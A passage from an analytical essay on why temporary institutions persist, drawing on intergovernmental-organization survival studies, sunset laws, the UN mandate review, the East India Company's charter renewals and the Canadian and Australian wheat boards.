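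A more serious limit of the IGO data is that they omit, by design, some of the clearest cases of temporary institutions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni included only organizations that states founded directly, which leaves out bodies created by other IGOs, such as the UN's peacekeeping forces. She also excluded provisional tribunals, such as the one for the former Yugoslavia, because their founders did not mean them to be permanent. An older study covering 1981 to 1992 found that bodies created by other IGOs died at a significantly higher rate than those that states founded directly.

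### Which kinds survive

Intergovernmental organizations cease to exist in clusters, usually around wars. A quarter of those in existence ended in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The rate rose again to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In Africa, it peaked as the colonial empires broke up.

Over the two centuries, European regional organizations were about seven times as likely to end as organizations open to the whole world, and African and American ones about six times as likely. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards for telegraphs or weights. When a technical body did end, its members usually moved its work to another organization, while members of security bodies tended to dissolve them or let them lapse.

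Of the 47 intergovernmental organizations that existed when the First World War began, 16 ceased to exist during the war or in the decade after it. The 31 that survived had on average twice as many members as those that did not, and most did technical work. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union, which still exist.

A large membership may protect an organization, because some members will find it useful even when others do not. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that the causation may also run the other way, because successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them.

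Debre and Dijkstra tested several explanations together and found that staff size mattered most. They classed an IGO as large if it had more than 50 permanent employees. A large organization's risk of death was about a ninth of a small one's in their full model for the years since 1945, and a little under a quarter over the whole period since 1815. Only four large organizations in their sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council COMECON, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The first three ended after a world war, German rearmament and the collapse of communism in Europe, respectively. Wars between members, falling national income and changes in the balance of power had no significant effect across the sample.

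The link between larger staffs and survival fits the theory that staff help to keep organizations alive, but it does not prove it. Governments give large staffs to the organizations they care about, and would probably protect those organizations anyway. The data are also somewhat biased toward this result. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small if the historical literature did not suggest a sizeable staff, so they may have misclassified some larger organizations that failed and left little record. They checked old yearbooks and found that organizations seldom moved between size groups, but this is less reassuring for little-documented organizations that failed than for those that survived.

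The studies give mixed support to Keohane's argument that states keep institutions because replacing them is costly. Debre and Dijkstra found that states were less likely to replace organizations with elaborate rules and powers, as he would predict. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 61 successor bodies, which shows that states are quite willing to replace old institutions with new ones.

*Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, a study of 534 intergovernmental organizations, found that those whose tasks overlapped with others' were more likely to survive, but only when they also shared members. The proposed explanation is that powerful states like to have several forums so they can take each issue to the one that suits them. A few such states can keep a redundant body open, because formally dissolving it requires the members' agreement.

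### Do expiry rules work?

Debre and Dijkstra found that having a sunset clause or an amendment procedure in its founding treaty had no significant effect on whether an intergovernmental organization died. Their study comes closest to testing, for these organizations, the theory that an expiry clause shortens a body's life.

However, they combined the two provisions in a single yes-or-no variable, so a treaty that expires in ten years gets the same score as a permanent treaty that members can amend. The estimate is also very imprecise. In their most detailed model, the data are compatible with anything from a quarter of the usual risk of death to more than two and a half times that risk. The result is therefore not evidence that expiry clauses are useless.

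Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and more than thirty American states had one within about five years. These laws give agencies an end date and require a review before the legislature decides whether to continue them. Several states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and led to few closures.

Texas, which adopted its sunset law in 1977, has applied it longer and more seriously than any other state. Most state agencies come up for review about every twelve years. A commission of mostly legislators, with its own professional staff, examines each agency and recommends whether to keep it. If the legislature then does not pass a bill continuing the agency, it closes. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way and transferred the work of dozens more, but legislators have continued most of those they reviewed,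 often with changes. Nobody knows how many of the abolished agencies would have closed without the law.

In 2019 the Texas legislature did not pass a bill to renew the State Board of Plumbing Examiners, which licenses the state's plumbers, so the board was due to expire. Governor Greg Abbott overrode the expiry date by executive order, using disaster powers he still held because of Hurricane Harvey two years earlier. The legislature later renewed the board.

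### The United Nations mandate review

The United Nations has no general rule of this kind. Its *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, published in July 2025, examined nearly 4,000 resolutions and other texts that UN departments cite in their budgets to justify their work. A mandate here can be a single instruction, such as a request for an annual report, or the founding text of a whole body. More than 85 per cent of the texts contain no instructions on review or termination, though peacekeeping missions are among the exceptions. The report also noted a certain "inertia", a tendency to renew mandates by default even when they have a review date.

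The 85 per cent of mandates without an end date is a share of those still in use. Mandates with an end date will often have lapsed and dropped off the list, so the share without one is probably lower among all mandates ever adopted. A body without an end date can also be discontinued. The UN Secretariat serves more than 240 committees and similar bodies, and in about a decade member states created more than 60 and discontinued more than 50. That is a fairly high rate of closure, but not high enough to reduce the total.

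Eugene Chen, who writes about UN reform, objected to the review before the report came out. In *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (casquebleu, 2025), he argued that when UN departments duplicate each other's work, the cause is usually poor management and not their mandates. Most mandates are instructions to the Secretary-General, who has wide discretion over which department carries them out. Chen also thought that old mandates don't need clearing out, because new decisions supersede them, and he pointed out that most existing mandates date from the past ten years.

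The point about management is sound, and the officials themselves described poor coordination between departments. The age of the texts is weaker evidence, because an old task that states readopt every year or two always appears recent. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been at least 80 per cent identical to the previous version. More than 30 per cent of the subjects on which the Assembly passed resolutions in 1990 were still the subject of resolutions in 2024.

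Chen predicted that negotiations would be difficult because every mandate has defenders among governments and UN staff. An earlier review that grew out of a 2005 summit had collapsed in 2008 largely for that reason. On 31 March 2026, however, the General Assembly agreed on a process when it adopted resolution 80/251, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). The vote was 168 to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026).

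The resolution commits states to putting review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and encourages reviews every three to five years. States also promise to include clauses for retiring a mandate, but only "as appropriate". A review clause is weaker than an expiry clause, because the mandate continues if the review leads to no decision. The resolution explicitly keeps mandates valid until they are fully implemented or reach their own end date, unless states decide otherwise.

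States also agreed to review existing mandates, but they exempted several kinds, including mandates that create institutions, those in the UN Charter, and those connected with ongoing political situations that affect peace and security. The review therefore excludes the bodies that would be hardest to close, unless states agree to include them. A newly founded body would still get a review clause. The working group in charge has until 30 April 2027 to finish, so it is too early to judge how many mandates the process will end.

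The defenders Chen described have already appeared. *UN80 member states agree on modalities for review of UN mandates*, by ISHR, a Geneva organization that supports human rights defenders, describes a submission asking states not to review human rights mandates collectively. The submission argues that such mandates respond to victims' needs and are often polarizing by nature. That may well be right, but supporters of almost any mandate could make similar arguments.

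### What a renewal rate implies

Suppose a body has a three-year term, and its members renew it with probability *r* each time the term ends. It is certain to serve a first term, serves a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), so the body's expected life is 3/(1 − *r*) years.

| Chance of renewal | Expected terms | Expected life | Median life |
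|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 15 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 10 | 30 years | 21 years |
| 95% | 20 | 60 years | 42 years |

Raising the chance of renewal from 80 to 95 per cent may seem a small change to members at any one vote, but it multiplies the body's expected life by four. The difference is also hard to detect from the record, because a body with a 95 per cent chance at each renewal has about a 60 per cent chance of passing its first ten, and one with an 80 per cent chance still has about a one in nine chance of doing so.

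The same formula converts these findings into renewal rates. If every IGO had a three-year term, the median life of 65 years that Debre and Dijkstra found would mean about a 97 per cent chance of renewal each time. The 4 per cent annual risk of termination implied by Lewis's data on agencies would mean about an 88 per cent chance over the same term.

If the chance of renewal stays the same, institutions with longer terms last longer. With a five-year term, the top of the General Assembly's suggested range, a 95 per cent chance of renewal would mean an expected life of 100 years. But members might examine a five-year renewal more closely than a six-month one, so the chance might not stay the same.

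The assumption of a constant chance is unrealistic in several common situations. A war or a change of government can threaten many bodies at once, as the deaths of the 1930s and 1940s show. A body with a finite task should become easier to close once the task is done. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the risk to IGOs is highest in their first three decades and levels off at around fifty years, so early renewals should be more doubtful than later ones.

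A falling risk of closure does not necessarily mean that bodies become entrenched with age. Suppose half the bodies in a group have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each renewal and the other half have a 65 per cent chance. At the first renewal, 80 per cent of the group survives. By the sixth, most of the weaker bodies have gone and the survivors' average chance has risen to 91 per cent, although no single body has become harder to close. The average expected life in the group is about 34 years, compared with 15 years if every body had a constant 80 per cent chance. Estimating the life of temporary bodies from their first renewal alone would therefore give a figure that was much too short.

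## The East India Company's charter renewals, 1600 to 1874

A renewal rate measures how often a body survives, but not what anyone paid for its survival. Those payments are on record for the East India Company, the English firm that held the sole right to trade with Asia. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 for fifteen years, and it existed until 1874. It lost the last of its monopoly in the 1830s and spent its final sixteen years with neither trade nor territory.

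### A fifteen-year privilege loses its end date

The Queen granted the charter to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants. The official calendar of state papers, on British History Online, summarizes its terms. For fifteen years no other English subject could trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope without the Company's licence. Anyone who traded without one would forfeit ship and cargo, split equally between the Queen and the Company. The Company paid only fees, about £120 for drawing up and sealing the charter, and the Queen waived customs duty on its first four voyages.

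The charter had an end date, and the Crown could withdraw the privilege sooner, on two years' notice, if it proved unprofitable to the realm. But Elizabeth promised another fifteen years at the end of the term if the trade went well. The end date was weaker than it looked, because she had already agreed to a renewal unless someone showed that the trade did harm.

In its first few years the Company was more likely to close from lack of interest than by any decision of the Crown. By 1603 it had sent out only four ships, although its charter allowed six large ships and six small ones every year. Subscribers fell behind with their payments, and the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers, forced some of them to pay. In 1606, according to *The "Separate Voyages" of the Company*, most members wanted to wind up the business. Elizabeth's successor, James I, had also licensed a competitor, Sir Edward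 Michelborne, in 1604 to trade in Asia "notwithstanding any grant or charter to the contrary". The Company had expelled Michelborne for not paying his subscription, and he spent eighteen months on piracy instead of trading.

James then changed his mind. In 1609, six years before the first term was due to end, he issued a new charter that had no end date and lengthened the notice period from two years to three. The privilege would now continue until a monarch acted to stop it. The membership had also changed, and the new charter's list began with the Lord High Treasurer, who controlled customs and the export of silver, followed by the Lord High Admiral and the Master of the Horse. The Earl of Southampton joined too. The next voyage raised £82,000, more than any before it.

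Even without an end date, the Company's exclusive right depended on the king keeping his word. Charles I licensed a rival group of merchants in the 1630s. In 1640 he took the Company's stock of pepper on credit, sold it for cash and repaid only part of the debt. *There can be no Partnership with the King* (Bogart, 2015) traces the repeated renegotiations of the Company's monopoly and uses regressions to estimate how political upheaval, war and the state's capacity to raise revenue affected its investment in ships. Bogart argues that unstable and poorly funded governments held the Company back until the middle of the eighteenth century. If he is right, the early Company's monopoly was not firmly entrenched, and the Company had to keep paying for a right it supposedly already owned.

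### The rival company of 1698

After the Revolution of 1688, merchants outside the Company organized against it and petitioned Parliament. They wanted a share in the monopoly, which Sir Josiah Child and a small group of shareholders controlled, rather than a trade open to everyone. The House of Commons tried to combine the two groups, and when Child refused the terms, it asked the new king, William III, to give the Company its three years' notice.

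The Company then accidentally forfeited its charter by failing to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies. Child got the privileges back in October 1693 through "profuse bribes", according to *The Government of India*, Courtenay Ilbert's history and digest of the law. The new charter required the Company to take in £744,000 of new capital, limited each shareholder to ten votes, and allowed the joint stock to last 21 years "and no longer".

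Opponents also questioned whether a king could grant such a monopoly. After the Company had a ship, the *Redbridge*, detained in the Thames, the Commons resolved in January 1694 that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament forbade it. The Company's directors told their agents in Asia to ignore the resolution and show independent traders no mercy. In practice the trade stayed closed, but from then on the Company needed Parliament's support as well as the king's.

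In 1698, after nine years of war with France, Parliament needed money. The Company offered to lend the state £700,000 in return for a statutory monopoly. Charles Montagu, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted £2 million, and the Company's rivals were ready to help raise it at 8 per cent interest. Subscribers to the loan gained the right to trade with Asia in proportion to what they lent, and most of them combined to form a new English Company. Parliament paid the £160,000 annual interest from new duties on stamped paper and salt, including 3½ pence a gallon on English salt, which fell on everyone who salted meat or fish.

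*An Act for raising a Sum not exceeding Two Millions*, published by British History Online, allowed Parliament to end the monopoly by giving three years' notice at any time after 29 September 1711 and repaying the whole loan with any unpaid interest. The companies, the exclusive trade and the salt duty would then end together. The Crown could withdraw the monopoly under the 1609 charter without paying anything, but after 1698 it would cost £2 million, nearly half of what the state collected in a year. Because the government had to repay the loan first, its shortage of money became a reason for the monopoly to continue.

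The same Act allowed the old company to trade only until 29 September 1701. The old company subscribed £315,000 of the £2 million, which entitled it to keep trading on that scale after the deadline as a member of the scheme that was supposed to replace it. It already had ships, trading posts and experienced staff. It then obtained a private Act that kept it in existence until the state repaid the loan. The new company's privileges were worth little while the old one was still in business, and in 1702 the two agreed to trade jointly under 24 managers, half from each side.

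Completing the merger took another Act, and Parliament again charged for it. In 1707 the English Company lent a further £1.2 million without interest, and its exclusive trade was secure until 1726. The loan was "for carrying on the war", according to the full title of *An Act for assuring to the English company trading to the East-Indies*. The old company gave up its charters in 1709. The company that later ruled India was therefore legally the rival founded in 1698, although its people, ships and trading posts came largely from the company of 1600. The original company could be counted as ending in 1709 or as surviving until 1874.

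### Buying time with cheap credit

Parliament renewed the merged company's monopoly four times in the rest of the century, each time for a price.

| Act | Exclusive trade secure until at least | What the Company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1698 | 1711 | £2 million lent at 8% |
| 1707 | 1726 | £1.2 million more, without interest |
| 1730 | 1766 | £200,000 without interest; rate on the old debt cut from 5% to 4% |
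| 1744 | 1780 | £1 million more, lent at 3% |
| 1781 | 1791 | £400,000 to settle the state's claims |
| 1793 | 1814 | £500,000 a year from Indian revenue, which it rarely paid |

The 1730 renewal is the most revealing because the Company had competition. A group of opponents offered to lend the state the £3.2 million it needed to repay the Company, and to take over the Company's trade. Parliament refused and renewed the charter, and the Company gave up £200,000 and £32,000 a year in interest. Since someone else was willing to refinance the state's debt, that debt cannot by itself explain why the Company kept its monopoly. The Company also had working ships and warehouses and a record of years of customs payments, and a minister who switched lenders would have risked interrupting both the trade and the revenue.

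The interest cuts also cost the Company less than they appear to, because the state's credit had improved since the 1690s and lenders in general were accepting lower rates. When Parliament cut the rate on the Company's older loans to 3½ and then 3 per cent in the 1750s, it treated the Company much like its other creditors and gave it no extra years in return.

The timing of the 1744 renewal suggests that the state's need for money drove it. The monopoly still had 22 years to run, so the Company had no urgent reason to ask for an extension. But Britain had just gone to war with France, and ministers wanted to borrow a million pounds at 3 per cent. By selling the extension so early, Parliament also left opponents without a renewal date at which to object for the next two decades.

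In return, Parliament also passed a series of Acts between 1718 and 1732 that increased the penalties for independent traders, whom the Company called "interlopers", and for British subjects who invested in a rival company at Ostend, in what is now Belgium.

### From trader to government

The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1833 that it was "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should govern an empire. Stern (2011) opens *The Company-State* with this remark in order to question it. Stern argues that the Company was a kind of government long before its conquests, since in the seventeenth century it collected taxes, ran public health measures, founded settlements and made war. In 1687 the Company set up a town council at Madras with power to tax the inhabitants for a jail, a town hall and a school. Two years later its directors resolved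 that revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue would "make us a nation in India".

According to Reviews in History, Stern's evidence is compelling. It makes the Company an awkward example of mission redefinition, since the second mission existed early on. Still, its scale grew enormously after 1740. In 1748, during Britain's war with France, the Company copied the French by raising a small force of Indian soldiers at Madras. It added some Europeans whom it collected from ships or smuggled out of England. In 1754 Parliament gave it a code of military discipline. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and a coalition of Indian rulers at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

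The Company could now use Indian taxes to buy Indian goods and to pay the army that collected the taxes. Its employees also profited. In the early eighteenth century a junior clerk earned about £10 a year, on the understanding that he would trade on his own account. A parliamentary committee counted nearly £6 million in acknowledged presents from Indian princes and others in Bengal between 1757 and 1766, not including the grant to Robert Clive, who had won at Plassey. Many of those who came home rich bought Company shares or seats in Parliament, and the Company's constituency grew from a few hundred London merchants into a group that ministries had to take into account.

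In 1767 Parliament accepted the Company's hold on the Bengal revenue in return for an annual payment, as FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament* records. The payment was £400,000. Within five years the Company could not afford it. Famine had killed a large part of Bengal's population, wars in southern India were expensive, a banking crisis hit London in 1772, and unsold tea filled the warehouses. The Company asked for help, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, suspended the annual payment and limited the dividend until the Company repaid the loan.

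The Company, once a lender to the government, was now its borrower. If the Company failed, the Treasury would lose the loan as well as the customs duty on the Company's tea and any chance of receiving the £400,000. The Regulating Act of 1773 accompanied the loan. In it, Parliament appointed Warren Hastings as the first governor-general, along with four councillors, for five years. The Act also required the directors to pass on to ministers, within fourteen days of receiving it, any news from India about revenue, administration or war. Successive Acts extended Hastings's appointment until 1785.

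The Commons also resolved in May 1773 that any territory won by force or treaty belonged to the state. But neither the resolution nor the Act settled who was sovereign in Bengal, and ministers then had good reasons to leave the question open. The Company had the officials, the soldiers and the Mughal grant. If Parliament had abolished the Company, the government would have had to either abandon the revenue or create an administration for millions of people several months' voyage away.

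A constitutional objection to a government takeover also protected the Company for decades, and did so better than its own lobbying. Whoever controlled India could fill thousands of well-paid jobs, and many members of Parliament feared that a ministry with this power could buy a permanent majority. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill as an attack on chartered rights, and George III let the House of Lords know that he would treat the bill's supporters as enemies. The bill failed, and the ministry fell with it. Pitt's Act of 1784 was milder. It had a government board direct the Company's policy in India but left appointments to the directors.

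### The monopoly goes first

In 1788 the politician Edmund Burke called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", a phrase quoted in ProMarket. Over the next seventy years Parliament ended the Company's trading role and then its governing role, largely at the renewal dates. The Victorian historian J. R. Seeley noted in *The expansion of England* that the Company's great changes came exactly twenty years apart, in 1773, 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853.

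The Company lost very little in 1793. The *East India Company Act 1793* extended its exclusive trade for twenty years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice. Private merchants got a small allowance of space on the Company's ships.

By 1813 the Company's position was much weaker. Merchants and manufacturers in Liverpool, Glasgow, Bristol and other towns petitioned for the India trade, at a time when war with Napoleon had shut them out of much of Europe. The Company had not faced such concentrated opposition for most of the eighteenth century. It was also no longer useful as a lender. The £4.2 million that the state owed it had fallen from about a twelfth of the national debt in 1744 to well under a hundredth by 1813. Its wars had left it deep in debt, and it had again asked Parliament for loans. Parliament opened the India trade to all British merchants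 but left the Company the China trade and the tea monopoly for another twenty years. The title of *An Act for continuing in the East India Company* reflects Parliament's priorities, listing possession of the Indian territories before "certain exclusive Privileges".

In 1833 free traders renewed their campaign, and the Company gave up the China trade and all its other commercial business. Parliament guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10½ per cent on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, and the state could buy them out from 1874 at £200 for every £100 of stock. The money was to come from the revenues of India, whose taxpayers had no vote, so British voters had little reason to object to the cost.

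The Company kept the government of India for another twenty years, although it no longer traded. Macaulay found the arrangement strange but spoke in favour of it, partly because he distrusted the alternative of giving the jobs to ministers. Raianu (2025), reviewing Stern's later work, notes that *The Company-State* ends in this period, as a centralizing national state began to take control of the empire.

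In 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's rule indefinitely, until Parliament decided otherwise. Indian associations in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras had petitioned for reform. The renewal weakened the Company's position, because a fixed term had promised it twenty years and Parliament could now remove it at any time. Parliament also took away the directors' power to appoint the civil service and gave the posts to the winners of competitive examinations. The directors' friends lost the benefit they most valued, and the change answered the old fear that a ministry would use the jobs to buy votes.

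In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's own soldiers, the Crown took over the Company's territories, army and civil service. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior official at its London office, had drafted an unsuccessful petition to Parliament against the Company's abolition. Much of the staff moved to the Crown's employment, and the outgoing directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the new council that advised the minister for India. The Company survived mainly to pay its shareholders their dividend. The state bought them out as soon as the terms of 1833 allowed, and the encyclopedia article *East India Company* gives 1 June 1874 as the date the Company ceased to exist. It had lost its monopoly on trade with India about sixty years earlier, and on trade with China about forty years earlier.

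### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company began with a stronger charter and ended sooner. In 1602 the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged several trading companies into one and gave it a monopoly for 21 years. *Charter of the East India Company* notes that the English charter of 1600 lacked the explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy that the Dutch company had from the start. The Dutch company too paid for renewals, including 1.5 million guilders in 1647 for another 25 years. But a war with Britain in the 1780s ruined its finances, and after French troops helped to overthrow the Dutch government in 1795, the new rulers dismissed the directors. They let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, so the monopoly and the company ended almost together. The state took over the company's debts and, as the British Crown did in India, its colonies.

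### Lobbying or the state's own interest

Lobbying plainly influenced some of these decisions. Courtiers joined the Company in 1609, Child paid bribes in 1693, and the old company paid to continue past its end date in 1701. These people were defending a rent, the extra income that comes from keeping others out. Each time, the Company asked for something the government of the day had little reason to give.

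For most of the eighteenth century, though, the state's interest explains the renewals better than lobbying does. Ministers approached the Company as often as it approached them, usually during a war. After 1765 they had a second reason to preserve it, because it governed territory they wanted to keep but did not want to run themselves. The timing of the privilege's end also fits state interest a little better. The India monopoly ended when the Company's loans no longer mattered to the Treasury, even though its shareholders and returned officials were still rich and well placed in Parliament. The Company's rule in India lasted as long as ministers found it convenient, and ended within a year of a rebellion that made it a liability.

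That test is inconclusive because several other things had changed by 1813. Opposition from the provinces was stronger, more people believed in free trade, and the Company's finances were worse. Any one of these might have ended the monopoly even if the Company had still been a major creditor. The Company's own conduct also helped create the state's interest. Ministers needed a governor for Bengal because the Company's army had conquered it, mostly without consulting them.

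Historians study the Company because it lasted, so its history shows what is possible rather than what is usual. A body can outlast its end date by investing in its replacement, and a government can borrow so much from a monopolist that ending the monopoly becomes expensive. None of the Company's end dates closed it, but from 1813 Parliament used them to take away its powers in stages. A similar English monopoly, the Royal African Company's, ended much sooner. A royal charter of 1672 gave that company the sole right to trade with West Africa. Parliament opened the African trade to any merchant who paid a 10 per cent duty in 1698, the same year it sold the India trade for £2 million, and dissolved the Royal African Company in 1752. That company had neither made a comparable loan to the state nor conquered a province it could tax. This fits the view that debt and territory kept the East India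 Company alive, but the two companies also differed in their cargoes, rivals and profits, and comparing only two companies cannot separate these causes.

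## Wartime crop-marketing monopolies in Canada, Australia and the United States

Crop monopolies from the two world wars can be compared more closely than the East India Company and the Royal African Company, because governments set up similar bodies for the same crop in similar circumstances. Canada created nearly the same wheat board twice. It wound up the first in 1920 after one harvest, but the second gained a monopoly in 1943 and kept it until 2012.

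### How a compulsory marketing board works

A compulsory marketing board is the only buyer to whom farmers may legally sell a crop. The board sells the crop, deducts its costs from the total receipts and pays every farmer the same average price for the same grade. Economists call this averaging "pooling" and the monopoly a "single desk".

In *The Canadian Wheat Board, Socio-economic Vulnerability and the Neo-liberal State*, the legal scholar Jane Matthews Glenn (2015) explains that the board paid farmers about 75 per cent of the expected average price on delivery and the rest once it had sold the crop. The federal government guaranteed the first payment. If the board expected $240 a tonne and got only $160, farmers kept their $180 and taxpayers covered the loss.

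Suppose three farmers each grow 100 tonnes of the same grade of wheat. The first, who has debts and nowhere to store grain, sells at harvest, when most farmers are selling, for $200 a tonne. The second sells in midwinter for $240, and the third sells in spring for $280. A board that sold the same wheat at the same times would take in an average of $240 a tonne. If its costs were $6 a tonne, it would pay each farmer $234 a tonne.

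| When the farmer would sell | Price alone | Pool price | Pool price if the board sells for 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | $200 | $234 (+$34) | $246 (+$46) |
| Midwinter | $240 | $234 (−$6) | $246 (+$6) |
| Spring | $280 | $234 (−$46) | $246 (−$34) |

Pooling alone moves income from the spring seller to the harvest seller without adding any. If the monopoly also lets the board charge 5 per cent more, farmers gain as a group but the spring seller still loses. The board would have to raise prices by about 19 per cent to make that farmer better off in the pool. These figures leave out the cost of storage and the risk that prices fall over the winter, so the spring seller's real loss would be smaller. Even a well-run board therefore gives some farmers a good reason to want to leave, usually those with storage, good timing or a buyer nearby.

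Consumers can also lose if the board controls the home market. The Productivity Commission's *Single-desk Marketing* (2000), a staff paper from the Australian government's independent advisory body, concluded that many of Australia's crop schemes raised domestic prices relative to export prices.

### Canada's two wheat boards

In 1917 the Canadian government suspended trading in wheat futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now) and put a wartime board in charge of prices. It let trading resume on 21 July 1919. Speculators drove the price up so quickly that the government stepped in again ten days later and created the Canadian Wheat Board to sell that year's crop (Kheraj 2012, *Changing the Wheat Board, Part I*).

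Farmers were wary of the board at first, but most soon wanted to keep it. In December 1919 a large Saskatchewan co-operative called for a permanent national board with seats for farmers. The government and its supporters in the grain trade saw no justification for such a body in peacetime, according to the Canadian Wheat Board's *History*, and ministers disbanded the board in 1920. The average price of wheat fell from $2.51 a bushel that year to $1.65 in 1921. Many farmers blamed the return to the open market, although a general depression had begun and would have pushed prices down anyway.

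By 1922 the farmers' campaign to bring back the board had won the necessary laws, and the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (1922) met that July to consider giving a revived board the same role as in 1919. But nobody could be persuaded to run it, and the farmers formed co-operatives instead. These Wheat Pools sold about half of the prairie crop until prices collapsed in 1929, which left the Pools close to bankruptcy.

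Parliament created a second Canadian Wheat Board in 1935, shortly before an election. Within months a newly elected Liberal government announced that it planned to abolish the board, according to The Western Producer's *CWB reform proves a long, winding road* (1996), and for a couple of years the board did very little. Selling to the board was voluntary, so farmers delivered to it mainly when the market price was below its guaranteed price, the sociologist André Magnan writes in *Canadian Wheat Board*. This left the government with the losses from bad years, while private traders got the business in good years.

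The war made the voluntary system unworkable. Prices rose, farmers sold to private traders, and the board could not obtain the wheat that Canada had promised its allies. In September 1943 the government stopped futures trading and made the board the sole buyer of western wheat, with the support of every political party.

Farmers wanted to keep the wheat board in both 1920 and 1945, so their support cannot explain why only the second board continued into peacetime. In 1920 the government had no further use for a wheat monopoly, but after the Second World War it signed a five-year contract to supply Britain and wanted the board to carry it out. The board had also grown from 35 staff at the outbreak of war to more than 700 in 1946, and prairie politicians remembered what had happened to the open market in the 1930s. Any of these might have been enough to keep the board in place, and it is impossible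 to tell from two cases which mattered most.

The board's Act would lapse unless Parliament renewed it every five years, until Parliament made it permanent in 1966 or 1967 (accounts differ). Parliament later took some sales away from the board, including feed grain sold within Canada in 1974 and oats in 1989, but the board kept its wheat monopoly.

By then some of the larger, more commercial farmers wanted to sell their grain themselves. In August 1993 the government opened barley exports to the United States by regulation. The Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, the 1920s co-operative that had become the country's largest grain-elevator company, sued, and within six weeks a court ruled that ministers had exceeded their powers under the Act. Members of Farmers for Justice then drove grain over the border without permits, and some went to jail.

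In 1997 the Canadian government asked farmers to vote on the Canadian Wheat Board's barley monopoly, and 62 per cent chose to keep it. The next year the government reformed the board so that farmers elected ten of the fifteen directors, and it promised that any change to the monopoly would need a farmers' vote. In 2007 a Conservative government that opposed the monopoly held another barley vote, in which 38 per cent chose the monopoly, 14 per cent an open market, and 48 per cent a middle option under which the board would compete with private buyers. Ministers added the last two shares together and declared a majority for change. Supporters of the board replied that the middle option could not last, because the board owned no grain elevators and would depend on its competitors for them.

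The Conservatives lacked the seats to change the law until they won a majority in 2011. That summer the board held a vote in which 62 per cent of farmers supported its monopoly on wheat and 51 per cent its monopoly on barley. The government ignored the result and did not hold the vote that the existing Act required. Its bill passed the House of Commons by 153 votes to 120, according to MyParliament, and survived several court challenges. The requirement to hold a vote was part of an ordinary law, which a later Parliament was free to repeal. The monopoly ended on 1 August 2012. The board continued as a voluntary grain company, with up to five years to find private owners, and became G3 Canada.

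### Australia's monopoly shrinks and then breaks

Australia also pooled its wheat in the First World War and stopped soon afterwards. It set up a new board in 1939, and in 1948 Parliament passed a five-year law giving a peacetime version of the board the power to acquire all the wheat grown in the country. The Productivity Commission's *Wheat Export Marketing Arrangements* (2010) describes the series of Acts that extended the board's life until 1999. The board's powers narrowed over that period. From 1979 it could permit growers to deliver directly to some domestic customers, and from 1984 it could let buyers of animal feed deal directly with growers. In 1989 Parliament ended the domestic monopoly but left the board in control of exports. These changes came five years apart, which suggests that legislators used the renewals to loosen the monopoly, much as the British Parliament did with the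 East India Company after 1813.

In 1999 the government turned the board into AWB, a private, grower-owned company. An AWB subsidiary kept the export monopoly and could veto competitors' bulk exports. Between 1999 and late 2006 the subsidiary allowed only two such shipments, one of them to Iraq, which by then refused to deal with AWB. An official review in 2000 found no clear evidence that the monopoly benefited Australia, but the monopoly remained in place.

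In 2005 a United Nations inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that AWB had paid bribes to Saddam Hussein's government to sell wheat under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq buy food while it was under sanctions. Farmonline's *Looking back at a decade of deregulation* (2018) calls the finding the "seismic event" that led to the end of AWB's monopoly. A royal commission led by the judge Terence Cole reported in November 2006 that AWB and its subsidiary might have broken Australian law.

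Even after the scandal discredited AWB, ministers tried to save the monopoly. They moved the veto from AWB to the agriculture minister, who rejected 120 of the 130 applications from other exporters over the next year and a half. In 2007 they planned to give the monopoly to a new company owned by growers, or to a part split off from AWB. A Labor government took office that December, abandoned the plan and ended the monopoly. From 1 July 2008 any accredited trader could export wheat in bulk.

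The old board also survived as a legal entity. In 1999 the government renamed it the Wheat Export Authority and gave it the job of regulating exports. After two more name changes, it was licensing exporters, with about fifteen staff and a charge of 22 cents on every tonne exported. In 2010 the Productivity Commission recommended closing it in 2011, because the benefits of licensing were nearly over and the costs would become harder to remove the longer it lasted.

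### Potatoes and raisins

In Western Australia, a state corporation set up under a 1946 Act controlled who could grow table potatoes, as well as the varieties, quantities and prices. By 2016 every other Australian state had given up such controls, and Western Australia's growers wanted a date for deregulation. PotatoPro's *West Australian potato farmers demand deregulation date as concern grows over uncertainty* (2016) reports that about 85 growers met a minister that February, and that growers said the industry had "collapsed" amid speculation about when deregulation would come.

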